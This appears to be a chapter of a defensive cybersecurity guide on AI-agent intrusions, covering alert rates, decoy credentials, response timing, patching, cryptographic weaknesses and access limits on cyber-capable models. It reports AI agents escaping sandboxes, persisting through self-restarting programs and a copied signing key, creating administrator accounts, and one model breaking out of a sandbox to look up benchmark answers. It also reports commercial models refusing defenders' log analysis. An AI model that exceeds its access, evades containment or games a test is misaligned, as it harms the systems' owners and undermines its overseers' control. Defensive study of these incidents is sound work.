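Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real intrusions are rare. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents and checks each one hourly, for a total of 720,000 checks in a 30-day month. Suppose also that its monitor catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags a healthy one in 0.1% of checks. If intruders compromise one agent a month on average, the team gets about 720 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a month, so about one alert in 800 is real.

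Requiring two unrelated signals, each with those error rates, cuts false alarms to about 0.7 a month and still catches 81% of compromised agents. Roughly half of the alerts are then real. In practice the gain is smaller because signals are seldom unrelated. An unusual but legitimate task may set off several at once.

CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters and their software sort through more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 warnings a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. Many leads can belong to one intrusion, so this ratio isn't a false-alarm rate.

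### Signals worth watching

A credential used from a new network address may have been stolen. Elastic has rules that raise an alert when a long-lived cloud key is first used from a new address, or when several addresses use the same token. Cloud services often move programs between addresses, so these rules work better if a firm routes its agents' traffic through a few fixed ones. The rules also miss intruders who work from inside the firm's network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a stolen key to join its private network and sent commands through ordinary public websites. noze points out that filters that block suspicious addresses let this traffic through because such sites have excellent reputations.

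Access outside the task is a more direct sign, but it can be hard to judge. Ana's agent might have a good reason to open a second contract, but not to read 30 passwords in a minute or to start checking what its credential allows on a cloud service. A program that has done the same job for months rarely needs to check its permissions.

An attacker may also use many accounts. The attacker at Perplexity used about 40, which could together make 400 requests a second under a limit of ten per account. To catch this, a firm has to group accounts by behaviour. It can look for accounts that request the same things in the same order, or for a new account that starts where a blocked one left off.

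Some patterns in an intruder's commands suggest that it is an agent. Hugging Face's responders noticed commands that repeated something already done, and skilled moves followed by malformed or pointless ones. A firm's own agents can make the same mistakes, and Elastic recommends using these signs only as context for other alerts.

Decoy credentials avoid most of the false-alarm problem. A decoy is a fake key or password that no legitimate user has a reason to use. The security team leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a secrets store or an old code repository, and gets an alert if anyone tries it. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires", which may include decoy credentials, to its research systems.

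Suppose the secrets store at Ana's firm holds 40 real secrets and four decoys that look just like them. An intruder who tries one at random has a 9% chance of hitting a decoy and setting off the alarm. The chance rises to 66% for an intruder who tries ten and 99% for one who tries 30. Decoys therefore work best against attack agents that test everything they find, while a patient intruder may go unnoticed. If one of the firm's own agents tries a decoy, that is also worth investigating, because the agent is looking for access it wasn't given.

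### How many moves a slow response allows

Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to move from one system to the next. The intruder can make up to 432 moves if the firm takes three days (4,320 minutes) to cut off access, but only one if the firm takes 15 minutes.

That assumes the intruder attacks one system at a time. Agents can work in parallel, so they might use each captured system to attack another, and the number of captured systems would then double every ten minutes.

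| Time until the firm cuts off access | Moves in sequence | Further systems captured if the number doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 63 |
| 3 days | 432 | Everything within reach |

At that rate, an intruder would take 80 minutes to capture all 200 systems that the sales-report agent can reach. Doubling is close to a worst case, because many attempts fail and captured systems often give access to the same systems. But if an intrusion spreads that quickly, cutting the response time from three days to one might protect no additional systems, while cutting it from an hour to 15 minutes could protect dozens.

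The nearest real figure to the ten minutes is "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their first move onto another system. An earlier report from CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminals in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds. A 15-minute response would therefore come before the average intruder reached a second system, but more than 14 minutes after the fastest had.

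Some attackers can steal data without first moving between systems on a network. CrowdStrike describes a group that takes over an employee's single sign-on account and starts stealing data from online services in under five minutes. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports another case in which theft began within four minutes. People can hardly respond that fast, so the victim company has to rely on limiting what each account can open.

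Defenders are usually slower. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, forum user skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. At one move every ten minutes, they could have made 360 moves in that time. Investigators counted 7,677 actions on the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds, though most actions in the attack failed.

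According to Breached.company (2026), Hugging Face's security tools connected the signals correctly but rated the alert's severity too low. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Deciding what an alert means is often the longest part of a response. Suppose a firm's alert takes five minutes to appear, a person takes 30 to judge it, and cutting off access takes ten. An intruder then has 45 minutes, enough for four moves. Elastic reports that AI cut the time its security team needs to judge an alert from 30 minutes to under three. The same cut here would leave the intruder 18 minutes, enough for one move. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If notification took the full 30 minutes and staff spent another 30 ruling out a false alarm,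 an intruder could make six moves.

### Revoking access in order

The security team should first pause the agent and cut its network connections. Deleting it would destroy evidence. The team also has to stop any copies, helpers and queued tasks. At Hugging Face, the intruding agents had built a group of self-restarting programs on 11 servers, so deleting them one at a time would have achieved little. The activity ended after the company cut off network access.

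The team next revokes the agent's tokens, starting with any refresh token, since a thief could use it to get new ones. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the login service has revoked it. The team has to make those services reject the token or wait for it to expire.

The team must then shut the intruder out of the secrets store, or the intruder can read any replacement secrets. Next, it replaces every secret the intruder could have read, starting with keys that can issue other credentials. Replacing only the secrets that appear in the logs isn't enough. A simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Investigators found the rest by working out the encoding, and one stored object held 136 keys.

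The fourth task is to find everything the intruder created. On 26 June, OpenAI's test agents obtained an administrator token at 20:15 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. Cancelling the token would have left both accounts working. After an alert about unusual identity requests on 19 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, stopped six workloads they had started, and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages. The team should also look for changed code, new scheduled tasks and copied signing keys. A copied signing key let agents back into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

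The firm should restore service only then, using clean copies and narrower credentials. It also needs to close every route the intruder used, which OpenAI failed to do in its clean-up on 5 July.

A firm should practise this sequence and time it. Finding out which other programs will stop working when the firm revokes a key is often the slow part, and it is much easier to do before an attack.

### When software should act alone

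At these speeds, waiting for a person to review an alert can cause large losses, but so can an unnecessary shutdown. Automatic action is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, is greater than the loss from the interruption.

Suppose stopping an intruder early saves $50,000. Pausing one agent for half an hour costs $20 in delayed work, while shutting down the customer database costs $20,000.

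| Action | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $20 | 0.04% |
| Shut down the customer database | $20,000 | 40% |

In the monitoring example, about one in 800 single-signal alerts was real. That rate justifies pausing an agent automatically, even though nearly every pause is unnecessary, but it is far too low to justify shutting down a database. Alerts that needed two unrelated signals were real about half the time, which would be just enough to justify a shutdown.

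Automatic shutdown also gives attackers a new way to cause harm. If a firm locks an account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole company. If a suspicious invoice pauses Ben's agent, a malicious supplier can stop the firm's invoice checks by sending one every half hour. Attackers can do this without breaking in, and may want the outage as a distraction.

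The best protection is to keep the automatic response narrow. The firm can reject the suspicious invoice and let the agent continue processing the others, or cancel a misused token without locking Ben's account. It can require a person's approval before software pauses more than, say, 5% of its agents in an hour. Broader responses should depend on signals that outsiders can't easily fake, such as the use of a decoy credential kept in the secrets store.

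OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The company is also working towards stopping tests when staff don't answer an alert quickly. Automatic shutdown suits a research laboratory, where a false alarm mostly wastes computing time and delays an experiment. A hospital would need to be much more careful about what it lets software switch off.

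### AI that investigates, and models that refuse

Hugging Face used AI to detect the July attack and to work out what had happened. The language models that sort its security alerts connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company then had agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from noise the attackers had created. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

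The team first sent the logs to leading models through their makers' commercial services, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. noze reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused the requests and treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and used it to decode the attackers' messages. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company.

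The filters may still be justified despite these refusals, because the same requests could come from a criminal trying to repair a broken exploit. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. But in this attack the filters hindered only the defenders, because OpenAI was running its test agents with reduced safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends that firms test their AI tools on real attack material before they need them, and keep an open-weight model as an alternative. A small firm without suitable hardware could instead check that its incident-response company has an open-weight model ready.

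AI investigators also make mistakes, as METR's outside team found when it used them to review about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Breached.company reports that the AI investigators sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that this was a real test of using AI to counter dangerous AI, and that the idea "came up short".

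That conclusion is too broad. METR asked why agents had acted as they did, and software often can't check the answer to that question. Hugging Face mostly needed to know which commands had run and which credentials had leaked, and its staff could check a model's answers against the logs. Neither investigation tested whether AI can stop an attack in progress.

Published results on detecting dangerous actions before agents take them are encouraging but limited. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replayed parts of the July attack to a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, so a firm can't tell whether blocking every flagged action would interrupt too much legitimate work.

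Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops AI defenders, reports that attacks fully compromised a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower when they were undefended, but that an AI defender contained the same attacks. Two robots are too few to estimate an error rate, and a comparison with ordinary security software would have been more useful than one with no defence.

Monitoring on this scale also costs money. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, then passes anything unusual to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A firm that rents its models can't see their internal activity, so it has to rely on the provider for those inspections and on its own logs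 for all other monitoring.

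## Finding and fixing flaws before attackers do

Software enforces every limit on Ben's agent. His token excludes payments, but that works only if the finance system checks what the token allows, and programmers make mistakes. Suppose the system's maker added a page for uploading many payments at once and forgot that check. Anyone with a valid token, even one that excludes payments, could use the page to move money.

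Before the flaw can be fixed, somebody has to find and confirm it. The software's maker then writes, tests and releases a fix, and Ben's firm installs it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but it has sped up installation far less.

### From discovery to installation

The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a tool from the software company Chainguard that used Claude Mythos to search one open-source project (a program whose code anyone can read and reuse). In six hours, the tool confirmed more than a dozen flaws, most of which let an outsider run commands without logging in. The steps after finding and confirming flaws depend more on people.

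| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a dozen flaws in hours | Very little |
| Confirmation | Trigger many flaws automatically | Judging whether a missing check is deliberate, and how serious it is |
| Repair | Write a possible fix | Getting somebody responsible for the code to understand and accept it |
| Testing | Write and run more tests | Checking customers' unusual set-ups |
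| Release | Draft the announcement | Coordinating with other makers that use the same code |
| Installation | Identify machines that need the fix | Waiting for a safe time to interrupt work, or for a supplier's approval |

Suppose confirmation takes 5 days, repair 10, testing and release 15, and installation 30, for a total of 60. If AI cuts confirmation and repair to 1 day each, the total falls only to 47 days.

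Old equipment can take much longer to fix. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update. If the manufacturer no longer exists, the hospital has to isolate the scanner from the network or replace it.

### Many flaws found, few known fixes

Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the largest defensive programme with published counts. Anthropic itself has also used its models to search open-source software, and the table shows the results.

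| Date in 2026 | Flaws found | Known to be fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The May figures are Anthropic's, quoted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and by Openwall (2026). The later figures come from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and an earlier count.

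Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had not received most of these findings, so the low shares don't show that they ignore nearly everything they receive. VulnCheck calculated in September that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. The rest were still waiting for someone to check or report them. In May, when Project Glasswing was less than seven weeks old, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%. They had fixed a larger share of the serious ones, 75 of 530 (14%), according to longform.social.

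The autumn figures are more worrying because the search added nearly 12,000 findings after early September, but only 15 more fixes were recorded. Slow record-keeping may explain part of the gap, since some maintainers release fixes without announcing them.

Project Glasswing as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Many of these are presumably in the participating companies' own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws these companies find and quietly fix don't appear in Anthropic's public record, so nobody outside can calculate an overall repair rate. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the lack of detail. His *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "a big problem" that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures.

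It is also hard to tell how many attacks the search has prevented. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic may have found the others before attackers did, or attackers may not have been interested in them.

### How a fix can help attackers

When the maker of Ben's finance system releases its fix, an attacker can compare the new version with the old one, see that the upload page now has a permission check, and infer that older copies lack it. The exploit_agent system automates this.

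Suppose 10,000 firms use the finance system, and each week half of those still exposed install the fix.

| Time attackers need to turn the fix into an exploit | Firms still exposed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | About 500 |
| 7 days | 5,000 |
| 1 day | About 9,100 |

The firms install the fix equally fast in all three cases, but an attacker who needs only a day finds about 18 times as many targets as one who needs a month.

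Software makers and researchers have long tried to manage this by delaying publication of the details. According to Anthropic, they conventionally wait until 90 days after finding a flaw or about 45 days after a fix appears, whichever comes first. The delay helps less when an agent can work out the details from the fix. In open-source software, the changed code is usually public as soon as the maintainer accepts it. In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch or on secrecy to prevent exploitation.

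Holding back the fix would be worse if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, as they may be when both sides use similar models. It is better to get the fix installed sooner. A software maker can update its customers' copies automatically, or run the software itself and fix every customer's copy at once. If Ben's firm can't install the fix immediately, it can switch off the upload page until it can.

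### A zero-day made with AI

Attackers exploit a zero-day before a fix exists, so defenders have no chance to patch first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes attackers developed with AI.

Criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and may have prevented the campaign.

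Google doesn't think the criminals used its Gemini model, but has high confidence that they used some model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are good signs that a model wrote it. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit.

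This kind of flaw matters to anyone who relies on limited credentials. The tool's developer wrote an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. The program didn't crash, so the usual automatic tests had nothing to detect. Google says leading models are good at noticing contradictions like this between what a developer intended and what the code allows, although they still struggle with large companies' complicated permission systems. Defenders can use the same ability to look for missing checks.

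### Testing with your own attack agents

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders need to build their own attack agents. Safeguards on commercial models don't restrain attackers who download a model and retrain it. Defenders who only search for flaws also learn little about which ones an attacker would combine, or in what order.

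They propose better tests of entire attacks, and agents that learn from practice instead of following fixed procedures. The strongest agents would work only in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems where the owner records everything the agents do. Their discoveries would help train separate agents that can detect and repair flaws but not attack. Developers would release each version according to how capable it proved in testing.

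OpenAI's similar but more immediate advice is that firms continuously test their own controls with attack agents. Ben's firm could build a copy of its finance system with invented suppliers and money. Whenever somebody changed the software or its permissions, an attack agent would receive a token like Ben's and try to make a payment. If it succeeded, the firm would hold back the change, fix the fault, and keep the attack as a test for later versions.

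Adkins and colleagues imagine a standing team, which they call VulnOps, that would search for flaws routinely, much as software companies now build and release code continuously. Eventually, software might be repaired automatically before release, and customers might write fixes for products they buy without waiting for the supplier. They describe all of this as speculation.

Suppose a thorough test costs $200 and a firm has 200 systems. Testing all of them every night would cost $14.6 million a year. A weekly test of only the ten systems that check credentials would cost $104,000 a year. Most firms should start with the systems that check credentials.

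**False reports.** daily.dev's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that reviewers confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 Glasswing findings, which leaves about 165 false ones. Maintainers sometimes reject a much larger share. According to VulnCheck, cURL's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner were not vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may have been real bugs that didn't affect security, but someone still had to read them. Testing one protection leads to fewer disputes, because an agent that makes a forbidden payment in the copy has clearly found a problem.

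**Broken patches.** A patch can stop legitimate payments or introduce another flaw. Zhuo and colleagues note that the standard tests of AI-written patches include few checks that the software's ordinary functions still work. A firm that writes its own patch for a supplier's product takes on more risk, because the supplier's next update may conflict with it. Adkins and colleagues also ask who would be liable if such a patch caused damage.

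Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. A firm that finds a flaw can help by sending a way to reproduce it, a proposed fix and a test. But a maintainer still has to review the fix, so companies that depend on the project should pay for some of that review time.

Agents that search for flaws can themselves create risks. The July breach of Hugging Face began in a hacking test. Zhuo and colleagues' proposal, published five months earlier, calls for strict isolation, but the breach shows how hard isolation can be to maintain. A list of unfixed flaws is also dangerous, because a thief who copies it doesn't have to find any. The team should protect that list as carefully as the secrets store.

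Testing an isolated copy also can't reveal a setting that is wrong only in the live system. The firm can check for such errors by running a few fixed tests on the live system, such as trying to pay one cent from a test account with a token that shouldn't allow payments. It doesn't need to run an attack agent there.

Continuous testing is most worthwhile for firms that write their own software and have staff to fix it. A small firm that buys all its software would gain more from installing updates promptly. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies urged organisations to fix old weaknesses during what they called a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The Glasswing figures suggest that much of the work in that window will be repair.

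### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics that programs rely on, so correcting a program's code doesn't remove them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found such flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies found them separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

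This matters for credentials that rely on digital signatures. The finance system uses a public key to check that the login service signed Ben's token. This is safe only if nobody can work out the matching private key from the public one. An attacker who worked out the login service's private key could issue a token that names Ben, permits payments and lasts a year, and the finance system would accept it. Short expiry times and narrow scopes wouldn't help, because the attacker would choose the forged token's expiry and scope. One way to catch the forgery would be to compare the tokens that services receive with the login service's record of those it issued.

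Nobody has reported such an attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery is new and valid but sees "no immediate threat". The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Intelligence agencies may be able to, so a defence contractor has more reason to hurry than Ben's firm.

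Specialists disagree about which algorithms are affected. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including most elliptic curves, which are the basis of many signatures. It still accepted larger curves and RSA, an older method, as stopgaps. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from this that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curves and RSA keys.

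A day later, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting keys that use P-256, a common 256-bit curve, when they belong to certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities. The decision fits Valsorda's reading, although Google did not say that anyone had broken the curve. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing on the discovery. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes him as advising people to assume that the discovery concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

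Whichever of them is right, the long-term remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards NIST has published, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on the secret keys that encrypt a connection, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards.

Post-quantum encryption is further along, and Whitehouse says it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Switching to it is also urgent, because someone can record a connection today and decrypt it years later. A ten-minute token in that recording would have expired by then, but the API key for Ana's customer database never expires and might still work. The switch therefore includes replacing such keys afterward.

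Signatures are harder to replace than encryption. A connection is protected as soon as both ends use the new encryption. But if the finance system accepts both old and new signatures, an attacker can forge an old one. As Valsorda points out, authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable key remains trusted. The firm has to update every program that checks tokens before it can switch off the old signatures, and a single old machine can delay the change.

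| Date | Planned change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA deadline for US national security systems |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems |
| 2030 | US deadline for keys in the government's most important systems; British deadline for the highest-priority systems |
| 2031 | US deadline for signatures in the same government systems |
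| 2035 | US agencies finish |

An executive order of June 2026 set the US dates from 2030 onwards, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The order came before the December warning, and the two AI companies now plan to finish years before those dates.

The new post-quantum algorithms carry their own risk. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the NSA's urgency surprised him because the algorithms are relatively new. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system depended on. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack has no practical effect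 on today's systems, and the NSA still recommends both standards.

For encryption, a firm can reduce this risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. More generally, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Ben's firm can start by adding the signature algorithm to its record of each credential, then asking its suppliers which products can't switch algorithms.

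## Government rules and limits on access to strong models

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, they told the US government first and kept their methods secret. AI companies make similar decisions about access to their models. A model that can find a missing permission check in a company's finance system will help an attacker as readily as the system's maker, so somebody has to decide who may use it.

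### Early access and verified users

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk security work such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and an older model answers the blocked requests instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The other version, Claude Mythos 5.2, has looser safeguards, but organisations have to apply for it.

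Security teams apply for access to Anthropic's most powerful models through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October by merging Project Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
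| Red Team | The same, plus authorised penetration testing | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Tests of power grids, flight systems and payment networks between banks | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

OpenAI has a similar programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to dig.watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*.

Members give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) reports that they accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. They must also accept data retention, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Retention is awkward for incident-response companies, whose logs contain many of their clients' secrets. By 15 December, members of the Defense tier must also stop using API keys and adopt a phishing-resistant login method.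 This rule is easier to justify because an account that can use Mythos is a valuable target, and the attacker at Perplexity was seeking access to two frontier models.

Restricting access to Mythos may hinder attackers less than the safeguards on Opus 5.5 do. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%. An attacker who got around the safeguards on Opus would therefore find only about 150 fewer of these flaws than one with access to Mythos. The difference may be larger for unknown flaws. One security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

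Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than its predecessor. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as strong, which would mean that most of the predecessor's extra blocks were mistakes. The drop isn't enough to establish this, since a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

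Claude Enterprise customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone fixes them. This seems a good compromise for firms that want to check their own software and don't need a general hacking tool.

The main objection to verified access is that a company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic bars Chinese technology firms altogether, and a foreign grid operator that wants the Specialized tier must satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. US public bodies have an easier route. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that their verified security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

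### Removing attack material from an open model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, can't verify everyone who uses its Kimi models, because it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much, since whoever downloads it can train it to stop refusing. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

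| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have released.

An attacker can make up some of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent and each had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 96% of the time. The real figure is lower because the model will fail some tasks however many attempts it gets. An attacker who wants a better tool can also download DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot's restraint achieves little unless its rivals do the same.

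The cuts don't seem to have affected ordinary users much. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. The cuts do hurt defenders who write exploits to confirm flaws, though they can use DeepSeek's model too.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the curbs to growing fears of AI-driven hacking. Moonshot had another reason for restraint, because K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot published the new weights on 4 November, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. A month later, K3.1 Pro led the open models on one independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

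### How much time the limits buy

The National Academies think that access controls, limits on chip exports and limits on the distribution of models may slow the spread of the strongest attack capabilities. But they think these measures are unlikely to be "comprehensive or durable", because open models come from many countries. They expect long-term security to depend more on resilience.

Limits on access may give defenders months of extra time. The best Chinese models have trailed US ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. A firm that takes 60 days to install a fix for a newly found flaw could do so twice in five months, but a hospital that waits a year for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update could not install it in that time.

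Defenders also have to use their head start to fix flaws. Most of the flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software still have no recorded fix, so faster repair would probably help more than a longer head start.

Part of the case for open models is that verified access leaves some users out. A firm can run an open model without an American company's permission and keep its logs on its own machines. Hugging Face relied on an open model when commercial models refused to analyse the July attack. Outside researchers can also examine open models directly, and users don't lose them if the maker changes its terms.

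Nobody can monitor for misuse of a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. The lack of monitoring is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that is much better at hacking than anything already available. It is a weaker reason to restrict older models, because only law-abiding defenders would give up their copies.

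### Standards and guidance for agents

Governments have so far mostly given advice to organisations that run agents. On 17 February 2026 NIST launched a programme to develop standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three parts: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The programme is meant to speed up the use of agents and make them safer.

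NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had already asked the public for evidence on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents in development and in use (ANSI, *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems*, 2026). Replies were due by 9 March.

In Perplexity's reply, Li and colleagues argue that ordinary office security depends on assumptions about people. Firms give staff broad access because most employees mean well, fear of getting caught deters many of the rest, and people can do only so much damage before someone notices. A misled agent has no such fear and works much faster. Li and colleagues ask for guidance on delegation and multi-agent systems, and for security tests that change as attackers adapt.

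NIST has since published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 November it released a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and the defences against them (NIST, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. Without a shared vocabulary, buyers can't easily compare sellers' claims about prompt injection.

The guidelines are voluntary, and industry leads in writing the standards, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). This keeps costs low and lets agent developers correct mistakes early, but it is slow. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June the heads of the American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years".

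In May, those five countries published joint guidance that Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes as their first on agents. Organisations that follow its advice to limit agents' access and use them for low-risk work lose some of the convenience that made agents attractive. Individual agencies have since added their own advice. In August, Britain's NCSC recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Australia's ASD has given advice on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools.

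Voluntary guidance can still affect what a firm has to do. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects compliance demands to grow and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks. A firm that ignored the advice of five governments might struggle to convince a court, a customer or an insurer that it had been careful.

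### Practices for companies that test agents

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. It uses the Trump administration's term for all AI, "super intelligence".

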